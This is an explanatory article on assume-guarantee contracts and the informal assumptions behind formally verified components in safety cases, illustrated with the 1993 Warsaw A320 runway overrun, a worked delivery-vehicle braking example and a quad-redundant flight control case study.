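# Assume-guarantee contracts and the informal assumptions behind proven components in safety cases

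## What does a proof about one component leave unproved?

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what one part of a system does and what that part needs from its surroundings to do it. Engineers use these contracts for systems too large to verify in one piece. A safety case is an argument, meant for a regulator or whoever else has to approve the system, that the whole is safe enough to use. Contracts matter to a safety case whenever it relies on a mathematical proof about one part, because such a proof holds only under certain conditions. Someone then has to give reasons, which are seldom proofs themselves, for believing that those conditions hold on the streets or in the hospitals where the system will run.

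### Components, proofs and safety cases

A component is the part of a system that a proof is about, such as a braking controller or a single module of its software. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including other components, people, weather and the road. The line between the two depends on the task. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of programmers writing an operating system kernel, for whom the environment includes the rest of the same computer and the programs running on it.

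A specification states what the component must do, precisely enough for a programmer to build it. Formally verifying a component means proving, in steps that follow fixed rules of logic, that it meets its specification. Unlike testing, which samples the component's behaviour, a proof covers every case that its premises allow, including inputs nobody thought to try. Software can check the steps, which leaves little room for error, although Graydon (2014) points out in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that even a machine-checked proof might be wrong if the checker has a fault or someone used it improperly. The premises are a bigger concern. A successful check establishes that the conclusion follows from them, but not that they are true of a particular road.

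Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters, and most recently high-rise housing did so after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces this history to regulators setting goals instead of prescribing designs, and leaving developers to show how a system met those goals. The paper uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. A safety case for a vehicle on a private campus therefore does not carry over to a public road.

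The argument in a safety case consists of claims and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the vehicle stops before it reaches an obstacle". Evidence is whatever supports a claim, such as a test record, a calculation, field experience or a proof. Graydon reproduces a standard illustration in Goal Structuring Notation (a graphical notation for safety cases), in which the top claim, that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, is supported by claims about separate hazards. The first is that the developers have eliminated one hazard, and the evidence is formal verification. The claims about the second and third hazards only limit their probabilities, to below one in a million and below one in a thousand per year. Arguing hazard by hazard rests on a stated assumption that the developers have identified all the hazards. The proof therefore settles only the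 claim about the first hazard, and does not show that the list of hazards is complete.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that robust evidence of safety cases' effectiveness as a form of regulation is lacking, and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible. Without the right attitude, safety cases can also turn into paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan. Including a proof could make this worse or better. The proof is the most rigorous item in the file, and a hurried reader may overestimate the rigour of the rest because of it.

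### The world, the specification and the requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the relation between a proof and its surroundings in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve. Their scheme separates three sets of statements. The requirement R describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. The specification S describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, where it reads sensors and drives motors. The third set, W, holds facts about the world that are true whatever the machine does. The three fit together as

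W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by logic from W and S, with no further knowledge of the world. (Zave and Jackson's own letter for W is K, for domain knowledge, and Jackson elsewhere writes E, for environment.)

W is needed because customers mostly want things that a machine cannot bring about directly. Jackson's example is a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the controller can only switch the motor, set its direction and read a sensor at each floor. Two facts about the lift connect what the controller can do to what passengers want. The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car 0.25 inch below the floor. If wear increases the 8 inches to 12, the car will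 stop 3.75 inches too high, even though the controller still meets its specification. Jackson had this kind of failure in mind when he wrote that the results may be disastrous even when the hardware performs correctly and the software satisfies its specification.

Zave and Jackson gave five conditions for calling requirements work finished, which Jureta (2015) quotes in full in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. Two of them require proof, one that R follows from W and S, and the other that W and S do not contradict each other. Without the second proof, an engineer could "prove" that a vehicle never hits anything from premises that can't all be true together, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Another condition limits S to what the machine can do, so S may not constrain the environment, mention events in which the machine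 takes no part, or refer to the future.

The remaining two conditions require much less than proof. The customer must accept R, and each statement in W must have been "validated (checked informally) as true of the environment". A programmer can also prove that the finished program meets S. The argument from program to specification to requirement can then be rigorous, but it still depends on W, which has only been checked informally.

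Jackson argues that more effort would not make all of W provable, because a street differs in kind from a computer. Manufacturers build computers so that, for practical purposes, engineers can rely on the formal description in the programming manual. Nobody has built the rest of the world that way, so any general statement about it is open to an unlimited number of exceptions. The terms in such a statement can also be vague. Jackson observes that there can be real doubt about whether one car hit another, but not about whether someone hit a key on a keyboard. "Obstacle" is similarly vague, since a child is one but a plastic bag blowing across the road may not be. An engineer can prove part of W, for instance by verifying the sensor's software too, but that proof will have premises of its own.

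### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) states that the aircraft was serviceable, and none of its findings suggests that a computer deviated from its design.

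An airliner slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, ground spoilers (panels on the wings that rise and destroy lift) and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in flight can cause a crash, so designers lock them until the aircraft has landed. A computer cannot sense directly that the aircraft has landed, so it has to infer this from other measurements. On this A320, the spoilers would extend only if a load of at least 6,300 kg compressed the shock absorber on each main landing gear, or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed, whatever the wheel speed. The crew could not override either lock.

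The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sharp change of wind over a short distance, and flew the approach about 20 knots fast, as Lufthansa's manual allowed where the runway was long enough. A tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots further increased their ground speed. The pilot banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, and the right gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only when the left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The aircraft could not stop in the remaining 1,275 m and left the runway at 72 knots. At its average deceleration, it would have needed about 310 m more.

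In Zave and Jackson's terms, S held but W did not. The designers needed the signs to be present whenever the aircraft was on the runway, but it rolled for nine seconds without them. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde suggests that the cause might have been one unstated premise, that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. This premise is false during aquaplaning, when tyres ride on a film of water. The investigators thought the aircraft was probably aquaplaning from the start of the rollout, but they attributed the nine-second delay to the left shock absorber, which stayed uncompressed until the aircraft slowed because the wings' remaining lift kept weight off it. The premise about the wheels and the premise that the gear compresses on the runway both seem to have failed, since the spoilers would have been released sooner if either had held.

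The role of the wheel brakes is less clear because the accident report is inconsistent. According to its narrative, the brakes required a wheel speed of 72 knots and started about four seconds after the left gear touched down. But according to its technical description, the 72-knot condition did not apply to the brakes, which in their primary mode depended on a different, computed reference speed.

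The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, and found that going around for another attempt had been justified and still possible. It also listed the design of the braking logic as affecting what the crew could do, and recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency way to use spoilers and reversers regardless of the logic. A false premise therefore explains only part of the Warsaw accident. But the premise about the shock absorbers was least reliable in a fast landing, and the airline's procedure for windshear called for extra speed. The premise held on ordinary days but became doubtful on a day when the runway was wet and the crew most needed every means of stopping.

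### A delivery vehicle on a dry road and a wet one

A simpler machine shows the same structure with numbers that fit on one line. Take a small delivery vehicle that carries parcels through a town. Its braking controller is a verified component. The vehicle never exceeds 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the controller commands full braking within 0.5 s of receiving a report of an obstacle ahead. The requirement is that the vehicle stops before it reaches the obstacle. The engineers assume three things about the environment:

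1. The sensors report every obstacle at a distance of 20 m or more.
2. From the moment of the command, the brakes slow the vehicle by at least 4 m/s².
3. The obstacle does not approach.

These assumptions, paired with the behaviour that the engineers have proved for the controller, form an assume-guarantee contract.

The distance the vehicle needs has two parts. It travels at full speed while the controller reacts, and then it brakes. For speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the total is

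vt + v²/2a = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m.

The obstacle is at least 20 m away, so the vehicle stops with 2.5 m to spare. This calculation covers every case the assumptions allow, because a lower speed, a quicker reaction or stronger brakes would shorten the stopping distance, and an earlier report would add room.

Now it rains, and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s². The braking distance grows to 16.7 m and the total to about 21.7 m. If the report came at 20 m, the vehicle hits the obstacle at roughly 3.2 m/s, or about 11 km/h. The controller kept to its speed limit and gave its command in time, so further checking of the controller would not have revealed the problem. The proof is still valid, because it covers only roads on which the brakes achieve 4 m/s², and this wet road is not one of them.

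A false assumption does not always lead to a collision. After the half-second reaction time, the vehicle has 15 m left and will stop within that distance if it decelerates at more than about 3.3 m/s². On a damp road that allows 3.6 m/s², the second assumption is false and the vehicle still stops in time, but the guarantee no longer applies. Avoiding a collision then depends on a margin that the engineers did not claim and that a second small departure from the assumptions could use up.

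The third assumption is easier to break than it looks. Even on a dry road with good brakes, the vehicle takes 3 s to stop, with 0.5 s of reaction and 2.5 s of braking. It travels 17.5 m in that time, and a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 4.5 m. Together they need 22 m, but only 20 m separates them.

These premises are of different kinds. Van Lamsweerde separates properties that hold by natural law, such as the formula for braking distance, from two kinds of assumption that can fail. A "domain hypothesis" describes the world as it is expected to be, such as his example that nobody uses a car's handbrake below −50°. The 4 m/s² figure is a domain hypothesis because it depends on tyres, brake pads and the road surface. An "expectation" prescribes how some other part of the world should behave when the machine cannot enforce it. The report at 20 m is an expectation about the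 vehicle's sensors, whose makers can at least be held to it and can perhaps prove some of it.

The third assumption is an expectation about pedestrians, cyclists and dogs, who are not bound by any contract. Their behaviour may also change once the vehicle is in service. Jackson insists that W must describe the environment as it will be with the machine installed and running, and he singles out human habits as notoriously hard to predict. People who learn that the vehicle always stops for them may become more willing to walk straight at it. Observations of the same streets from before the vehicle was introduced would then be poor evidence for the third assumption.

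## What exactly does an assume-guarantee contract state?

The assumptions about the delivery vehicle's sensors, brakes and obstacles are still written in English, as is the requirement that it stop in time. To prove anything from them, engineers need a definition of a contract that is precise enough to determine whether a controller satisfies a given contract and whether another contract could safely replace it. The definition they now use for such machines grew out of work on ordinary computer programs.

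### From preconditions to contracts

In 1969 Tony Hoare, building on work by Robert Floyd, proposed writing claims about a program in the form {P} c {Q}. This means that if the precondition P is true when the program c starts, the postcondition Q is true when c finishes. A square-root routine might have the precondition that its input is not negative, so the claim would not cover an input of −4. The precondition is already an assumption about the program's environment, here whatever supplies the input.

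Hoare's triples suit a program that takes an input, runs undisturbed and finishes, but a braking controller keeps running while the road around it changes. In 1981 Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a method for processes that exchange messages as they run. They gave each process an assumption and a guarantee about the messages so far, and required the guarantee to hold for one message longer than the assumption. This detail matters when two processes rely on each other. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, dealt with programs that disturb each other, for instance through shared storage. He added a "rely" condition, which limits the changes that other programs may make while this one runs, and a "guarantee" condition, which limits the changes that this one may make. A program that hands out ticket numbers might rely on other programs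 never lowering the counter.

Bertrand Meyer introduced the word "contract" when he built preconditions and postconditions into his programming language Eiffel, and he called the method Design by Contract. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, describes Meyer's rule for replacing a piece of software with a more specialised version: the replacement may weaken the assumptions and strengthen the promises, but never the reverse. (Meyer later used the same ideas to explain the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket.)

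Car and aircraft makers wanted contracts because they assemble parts from many suppliers. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, blame much of the rework between such firms on incomplete descriptions of the conditions in which a part will operate, such as missing failure rates. They see a contract as the technical counterpart of the legal agreement between firms. Their monograph brings several rival theories under one general scheme, in which a contract fixes a set of correct implementations and a set of legal environments. Assume-guarantee contracts are the most direct version of that scheme. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) had already set out most of the mathematics for these contracts in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, written for a European research project.

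### Behaviours, implementations and environments

The theory starts from behaviours, which are complete histories of every quantity that matters. For the delivery vehicle, these quantities are its position and speed, the position of any obstacle, the sensors' reports, the braking command and the deceleration that the brakes deliver. Two otherwise identical trips down a dry street are different behaviours if the braking command comes a tenth of a second later in one of them.

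A component is the set of all behaviours it allows. The controller decides when the braking command comes but cannot influence the weather, so its set includes behaviours with every kind of weather. An environment is also a set of behaviours.

A contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumptions A and the guarantees G are both sets of behaviours. An environment E is valid for the contract if

E ⊆ A

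so that everything the environment can do meets the assumptions. A component M satisfies the contract, or implements it, if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

which means that every behaviour of M that meets the assumptions also meets the guarantees.

For the vehicle, A contains the behaviours in which all three earlier assumptions hold: a report at 20 m or more, brakes that deliver at least 4 m/s², and no approaching obstacle. G contains the behaviours in which the vehicle stops before it reaches any obstacle. M is the engineers' controller, which holds the braking command until the vehicle stops. The earlier calculation, which gave a stopping distance of at most 17.5 m, proves that M ∩ A ⊆ G.

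The controller's reaction time of 0.5 s is a property of M and does not appear in the contract. A controller that takes 0.7 s would need 19.5 m to stop the vehicle and would also satisfy the contract, but one that takes 0.8 s would need 20.5 m and would not. The supplier can choose any design that stops the vehicle in time.

The following table applies the definition to four behaviours. In each, the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when the sensors report a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead.

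| Behaviour | In A? | In G? | Does the contract permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes deliver 4 m/s², command after 0.5 s, vehicle stops after 17.5 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brakes deliver 4 m/s², command after 1 s, vehicle needs 22.5 m and hits the obstacle | Yes | No | No |
| Brakes deliver 3.6 m/s², command after 0.5 s, vehicle stops after 18.9 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brakes deliver 3 m/s², command after 0.5 s, vehicle needs 21.7 m and hits the obstacle | No | No | Yes |

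Only a late command on a good road counts against the controller. The wet-road collision does not, because it lies outside A.

A vehicle that never leaves the depot also satisfies this contract, since it never reaches an obstacle. To exclude such useless designs, the engineers have to guarantee progress as well as safety, which may require another assumption. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) gives an example with an emergency-braking system whose supervisor chooses between moving, slowing down and stopping. The contract requires the supervisor to choose moving again and again, for as long as the system runs. It can do so only if the road keeps becoming clear, so the contract assumes that too. An earlier case study had assumed only that each urgent condition and each warning condition would eventually end. Narter and colleagues noticed that the two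 could then alternate for ever, so that the vehicle would never be free to move.

### Saturation, and what happens when an assumption fails

Write ¬A for the set of all behaviours outside A. The condition for satisfying a contract is then equivalent to

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

and G ∪ ¬A is the largest set of behaviours that a component can have and still satisfy the contract. A contract is saturated when G already includes everything in ¬A. Engineers can saturate any contract by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, and this changes neither its valid environments nor its implementations.

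Saturation is useful because people can write the same contract in many ways. One engineer may write the guarantee as "the vehicle stops in time" and another as "the vehicle stops in time if the brakes deliver 4 m/s²". With the same A, both versions accept the same controllers, and saturating them produces the same G. Saturation also simplifies the formulas for combining contracts. The convention is still in use, and *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) assumes from the start that every contract is saturated.

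The saturated form shows that a contract permits any behavior once A fails. A controller that speeds up when the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² satisfies the contract, as does one that brakes. If the engineers care what happens on a wet road, they have to specify it separately. Benveniste and colleagues did this in 2007 for a control unit with a second unit monitoring it. One contract assumes that the control unit has no fault and guarantees normal operation. Another assumes that the monitoring unit has no fault and guarantees that a particular dangerous output never occurs. If a system satisfies both contracts, at least one of these guarantees holds unless both units fail together.

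The vehicle's engineers could add a wet-road contract in the same way. It would lower the braking assumption to 3 m/s² and guarantee that any collision happens at no more than 3.2 m/s, the impact speed from the earlier wet-road example, rounded up. The existing controller satisfies this contract too. With both contracts, the controller would have a full guarantee when braking is 4 m/s² or more, a weaker one between 3 and 4, and none below 3.

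A real controller that causes a collision before an assumption fails still violates the contract, because it cannot foresee the failure. Suppose that the vehicle hits an obstacle at nine in the morning on a dry road, and that its brakes fade at five in the afternoon. Behaviours are complete histories, so the brake fade puts the whole day outside A, and this day alone does not violate the contract. But the controller would have caused the same collision on a day when the brakes stayed sound, and that day lies inside A and outside G.

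This argument needs a restriction on what counts as a component. Under the set definition alone, a "controller" whose behaviours all involve bad brakes would satisfy the contract, because none of its behaviours lie in A. No such controller can exist, because a controller cannot choose the condition of the brakes. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) therefore requires that components not constrain their environment, and an extended version of the 2007 theory separates the quantities a component controls from those it does not.

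### When one contract can replace another

Suppose that a supplier offers a controller proved against a different contract, C′ = (A′, G′), and the delivery company wants to know whether it will do in place of one that satisfies the original contract C = (A, G). The company can be sure of this if C′ refines C. For saturated contracts, that means

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

so C′ has weaker assumptions, stronger guarantees, or both. (It may also equal C, since every contract refines itself.) Any controller that satisfies C′ then also satisfies C, and any environment that is valid for C is valid for C′.

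Suppose C′ is the same as C except that it assumes braking of at least 3.5 m/s² instead of 4. Brakes that deliver 4 m/s² also deliver 3.5, so A lies inside A′. The written guarantee is the same, but saturation adds fewer behaviours to it because fewer lie outside A′ than outside A. C′ therefore refines C and is harder to satisfy. The engineers' controller needs 5 + 14.3 = 19.3 m at the lower deceleration and passes with 0.7 m to spare. The controller that takes 0.7 s satisfied C, but it needs 21.3 m at the lower deceleration and fails C′.

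Another supplier offers a contract C″, which guarantees that the vehicle will stop at least 2 m short of any obstacle but assumes brakes that deliver at least 6 m/s². C″ does not refine C, because a road on which the brakes deliver 5 m/s² is acceptable under C but not under C″. A buyer who compared only the written guarantees would miss this and prefer C″. Suppose a controller takes 0.9 s to react. When the brakes deliver 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 17.3 m to stop, so it stops 2.7 m short of the obstacle and satisfies C″. At 4 m/s², it needs 21.5 m and hits the obstacle. The problem also appears in the saturated guarantees, because this collision lies outside A″ and so falls within the saturated G″, but it does not fall within the saturated G.

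A contract states its assumptions A separately from its guarantees G in order to restrict the environments in which a controller may be used. The single condition "if A, then G" accepts exactly the same controllers, but if it were a guarantee with no assumptions attached, every environment would be valid, and a firm that sent the vehicle out on ice would be using it within its contract. Keeping A separate makes good brakes a condition that someone else has to meet. Under the rules of refinement, a replacement also may not demand more of its surroundings. Incer Romeo traces this point to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, who insisted that a refinement weaken the assumptions, although a plain "if… then" would not have required it.

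### Contracts that are impossible or too easy

A contract is consistent if at least one component can implement it, and compatible if at least one environment is valid for it. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) states that for saturated contracts these conditions reduce to G ≠ ∅ and A ≠ ∅, because a set with no behaviours doesn't count as a component or an environment. A contract would be inconsistent if it made no assumptions and required the vehicle both to keep moving for ever and to come to rest at the end of the day. No supplier could deliver it, so the mistake would soon come to light.

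An incompatible contract is more dangerous because every component satisfies it. If A is empty, M ∩ A is empty for every M, and the empty set is a subset of every G. Even a controller with no connection to the brakes vacuously satisfies the contract, and a proof tool would correctly report success. Zave and Jackson guard against the same problem by requiring a proof that the statements about the world and the machine do not contradict each other.

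Checking that A is not empty catches only the crudest cases. Suppose one engineer writes that the sensors report every obstacle at 20 m or more, while another copies from the data sheet that they report nothing beyond 15 m. Only behaviours without obstacles can meet both conditions, so A is not empty and the contract counts as compatible. The unconnected controller still satisfies it, because no behaviour in A includes an obstacle to hit. If someone added the assumption that every trip includes an obstacle, A would become empty and the check would fail. A more informative check is to look for a behaviour in A in which an obstacle appears and the vehicle has to brake hard, because without one the proof provides no evidence about braking.

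### What the definitions leave open

Leonard (2020) reviewed the 2018 monograph for the association Formal Methods Europe. She lost significant time to typographical errors in its mathematics and had to work out for herself what some passages were meant to say. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) formalised assume-guarantee contracts in Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs), which left less room for such errors. They proved, among other things, that saturating a contract does not change what satisfies it, and that the definition of refinement by sets agrees with the definition by implementations and environments. They also mention related work on contracts in another proof assistant, Isabelle.

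The theorems are true whatever the variables stand for, because the Coq version leaves the names and values of variables unspecified. The same results therefore apply to brakes, thermostats and bank software, but no theorem connects the symbol for distance to any particular distance on the road. Suppose the vehicle's sensor sits on the roof, 1.5 m behind the front bumper. The sensor team measures 20 m from the sensor, while the braking team's proof assumes 20 m from the bumper. The vehicle then has only 18.5 m in which to stop. Under the original contract, it needs 17.5 m and stops in time. Under the refined contract, with brakes that deliver 3.5 m/s², it needs 19.3 m and hits the obstacle, although the assumption is true as the sensor team reads it and the proof contains no mistake.

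Incer Romeo notes that engineers must decide how to model their components before they can write contracts, and that an analysis may not represent the real system if the model matches reality poorly. Part of that decision is which quantities to record. If the vehicle's behaviours record only distances along the road, a cyclist who crosses from the side looks the same as an obstacle that suddenly appears 8 m ahead. Both break the assumption about the sensors, but the engineer has no variables for stating an assumption specific to cyclists.

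The theory also cannot establish whether A is true. "E ⊆ A" becomes a mathematical statement only after someone has written down E. Engineers can model the town's streets and prove that the model lies inside A, but they then need measurements of brakes and road surfaces to find out whether the streets behave like the model.

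## What happens to the assumptions when components are combined?

Engineers can sometimes prove a contract's assumption from another component's guarantee instead of measuring it. For example, the braking controller's environment includes the vehicle's own sensors, and if the supplier has proved a contract for them, its guarantee may establish an assumption that the controller's proof relies on. Engineers discharge an assumption when they show that it holds, either by proof from another component's guarantee or by other evidence. A residual assumption is one that no component's guarantee discharges, so someone has to support it informally. Which assumptions are residual depends on how the contracts combine.

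### The composition rule

Take two saturated contracts, (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂). Their composition is the contract (A, G), where

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

When two components run together, only behaviours that both allow can occur. Each component stays within its own saturated guarantee, so the pair stays within both guarantees.

For the second line, start with A₁ ∩ A₂. This would be the right answer for two components that had nothing to do with each other. It is too strict for connected components, because each is part of the other's environment and may bring about some of what the other assumes. The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) corrects for this. It contains the behaviours that at least one of the two components rules out, and the rest of the world need not rule them out as well. An environment E is therefore valid for the pair exactly when

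E ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂

so whatever can still happen once both components keep their guarantees must meet both assumptions.

Incer Romeo derives the composition rule from three requirements. First, an implementation of one contract combined with an implementation of the other must implement the composed contract. Second, the first component together with any valid environment for the pair must form a valid environment for the second component. Third, the same must hold with the components swapped. The composition is the smallest contract in the refinement order that meets all three requirements, so it has the strongest possible guarantee and the weakest possible assumption.

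The rule goes wrong when applied to unsaturated guarantees. The earlier wet-road collision violates the written guarantee "the vehicle stops in time", so the rule would treat the collision as something the controller prevents and would accept wet roads as a valid environment. Narter and colleagues avoid this error by using a version for unsaturated contracts, which counts a behaviour as ruled out only if it meets a component's assumptions and breaks that component's guarantee.

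### Adding perception to the delivery vehicle

Suppose the vehicle's perception component (its sensors and the software that interprets them) has its own contract. The contract guarantees that the component reports every obstacle at 20 m or more, and it assumes that visibility is at least 50 m and that every obstacle is taller than 30 cm. The table shows what happens to each assumption when the engineers combine this component with the braking controller.

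| Assumption | Which contract makes it | After composition |
|---|---|---|
| Reports arrive at 20 m or more | Controller | Discharged by the perception guarantee |
| Brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Controller | Residual |
| The obstacle does not approach | Controller | Residual |
| Visibility is at least 50 m | Perception | Residual |
| Every obstacle is taller than 30 cm | Perception | Residual |

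The composed assumption A still mentions the sensors' reports, which are now internal to the vehicle. Benveniste and colleagues defined an operation in 2007 that removes such internal quantities. The new assumption requires A to hold for every value the quantity could take, while the new guarantee requires the composed guarantee to hold for at least one. A behaviour with a late report lies in A when the air is clear and the obstacle is tall, because the perception component rules out late reports in those conditions, but it lies outside A in fog, where nothing rules them out. A therefore covers late reports only if visibility is good and obstacles are tall, and timely reports only if the brakes are good and obstacles do not approach. The resulting contract mentions only the vehicle and the street, and guarantees that the vehicle stops before it reaches any obstacle if these four assumptions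 hold.

The controller had three assumptions and the pair has four. Combining the components removed an assumption about a device that a supplier could test and prove things about, and added one about the weather and another about the objects lying about in a town. The assumption about objects is doubtful in an important case, because a person lying on the road may be less than 30 cm high.

A guarantee discharges an assumption only if it is at least as strong. If the perception supplier offered 18 m, the assumption of 20 m would remain open, even though the controller needs only 17.5 m to stop. The engineers would have to prove the controller again under an assumption of 18 m, which they could do. (A supplier whose perception relies on a neural network may be able to promise 20 m only with some probability, which calls for a different kind of contract.)

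The engineers could then add a contract for the brakes, which might guarantee a deceleration of 4 m/s² on a dry road with pads at least 3 mm thick. That would discharge another assumption and introduce two more. A maintenance system might guarantee the thickness of the pads, provided that mechanics record their measurements correctly. Each such chain eventually ends in an assumption about rain, pedestrians or mechanics, and nobody can supply a proven component for those.

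### When each component relies on the other

In the example so far, the controller relies on perception but not the other way round. Now suppose the camera also estimates the vehicle's speed. The estimate is accurate as long as the vehicle stays at or below 10 m/s, and the controller keeps the vehicle within that limit as long as the estimate is accurate. Each team could cite the other's guarantee to discharge its own assumption, which looks circular.

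Applying the composition rule to these two contracts gives a guarantee that allows behaviours in which both promises hold and behaviours in which neither does. It therefore does not rule out a speeding vehicle with a wrong estimate.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, resolved this by taking account of time, as Misra and Chandy had done for messages. In their form of contract, if the environment has met the assumption up to moment n, the component must keep its guarantee up to moment n + 1. The circular argument then becomes an ordinary induction:

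1. At the first moment, no assumption can yet have failed, so both guarantees hold.
2. If both guarantees have held up to moment n, both assumptions have held up to moment n as well.
3. Both guarantees therefore hold up to moment n + 1, and so on for ever.

If either component ever broke its guarantee, there would be a first breach. The component responsible would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its own proof rules out.

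The controller also has to keep the speed within 10 m/s for one step after the estimate goes wrong. If a step lasts 0.1 s and the vehicle can gain 2 m/s every second, the controller needs a margin of 0.2 m/s. The engineers must prove this stronger claim for each component before they can use the circular argument.

The theorem can also require an assumption about how the components run. Abadi and Lamport joined two queues that each hold N messages and wanted to show that the result behaves like one queue that holds 2N + 1. In a style of specification where events happen one at a time, they could prove this only by assuming that the outputs of different components never change simultaneously.

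The induction works for safety properties, which can be false only if they are violated at a particular instant. It fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose the controller guarantees that it will eventually send a "ready" signal if perception does, and perception guarantees the same. If neither ever sends the signal, both guarantees hold because their conditions are never met, but the vehicle never leaves the depot. Abadi and Lamport give the same example with two processes that start at 0 and copy each other's value. Each will eventually reach 1 if the other does, yet both remain at 0. They call such failures "sins of omission" because they occur at no particular instant, so there is no first breach for the induction to exclude.

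A deadline removes the difficulty. Suppose each component must signal by moment 20, assuming that the other does too. At moment 19 the other is not yet late, so the assumption still holds and each component must signal by moment 20 whether or not it has received a signal. Components that only wait for each other violate this contract, and the fault shows up when someone tries to prove each component individually.

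Tsay later gave composition rules that do permit "eventually" assumptions. A sound rule never proves a false statement, but it may still fail to prove a true one. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* showed with simple counterexamples that several established rules have this weakness, mostly for "eventually" properties. A compositional proof can therefore fail even when the system is correct.

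### A flight control system with four computers

*Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) applies these ideas to a design for a NASA simulation model of a transport aircraft. Four flight control computers check one another. Each has one component for selecting among redundant sensor readings, one for computing the control laws and one for scaling the commands to the actuators, which move the aircraft's control surfaces. If some computers fail, the others increase their commands to compensate.

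The team, from the avionics firm Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, wrote a contract for each part and used a tool called AGREE to check that the contracts at each level imply those at the level above. The three parts of each computer had 11, 1 and 9 guarantees. AGREE used these to prove the 9 guarantees of a whole computer in 115 seconds on a laptop, and used the guarantees of four such computers to prove the 2 guarantees of the full system in 7 seconds. AGREE avoids unsound circular reasoning by putting the components in a fixed order. When it proves a component's assumption, it can use any guarantee from earlier moments, but for the present moment it can use only the guarantees of components earlier in the order.

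The two top-level guarantees are much narrower than the requirements they came from. The original documents required the aircraft's "handling qualities", which pilots rate subjectively, to stay at a certain grade after one or two failures. Backes and colleagues replaced this with two precise properties that they considered necessary for it. The average signal to each actuator stays within bounds however many units fail, and the number of valid signals never rises. The proof does not show that these properties are sufficient for a pilot to fly the aircraft well. The printed English for the second property also describes the number of failed units as falling, which is the reverse of the formula. AGREE checked only the formula, so the proof could not have revealed the mismatch.

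Writing and checking the contracts exposed several faults in the requirements. One rule defined how the computer should combine four sensor readings if their spread was less than a tolerance, and another applied if it was greater, but no rule covered a spread exactly equal to the tolerance. In another case the design broke a requirement, and the experts decided that the design was right and changed the requirement, as they often did in the project.

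The most instructive fault was a contradiction between two requirements. One set an actuator's gain (the factor that scales its command) to 0 if the actuator command had failed, and the other set it to 1 if the data link between computers had failed. If both failed, the gain had to be 0 and 1 at once. Neither the engineers who drafted the requirements nor those who formalised them had noticed. The solution was to give the first requirement precedence.

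In *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015) report a similar clash in the same system, between the rule for a failed link and a rule that set the gain to 0 if the link declared the output part faulty. They attribute the clash to a missing assumption, that a failed link will not report the output part as faulty. A rule of precedence requires nothing of the broken link, but the added assumption requires it to fail in this particular way, and somebody would have to find evidence that it does.

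Such contradictions can make a compositional proof worthless, because the proof takes the component contracts as premises. Gacek and colleagues saw this in a graduate class, where six teams of four students specified the software for a microwave oven. All six proved the oven's safety requirements from their component contracts, but only one team had written contracts that could be implemented. Another team required the remaining cooking time to fall while the oven was cooking, and also to stay the same while the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a button. An early check in AGREE missed these errors because it looked only for some situation in which the guarantees could all hold. A real component needs a permitted output for every input that its assumptions allow. Gacek and colleagues warn that the wish to complete a proof can lead engineers to change component requirements until no component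 can meet them.

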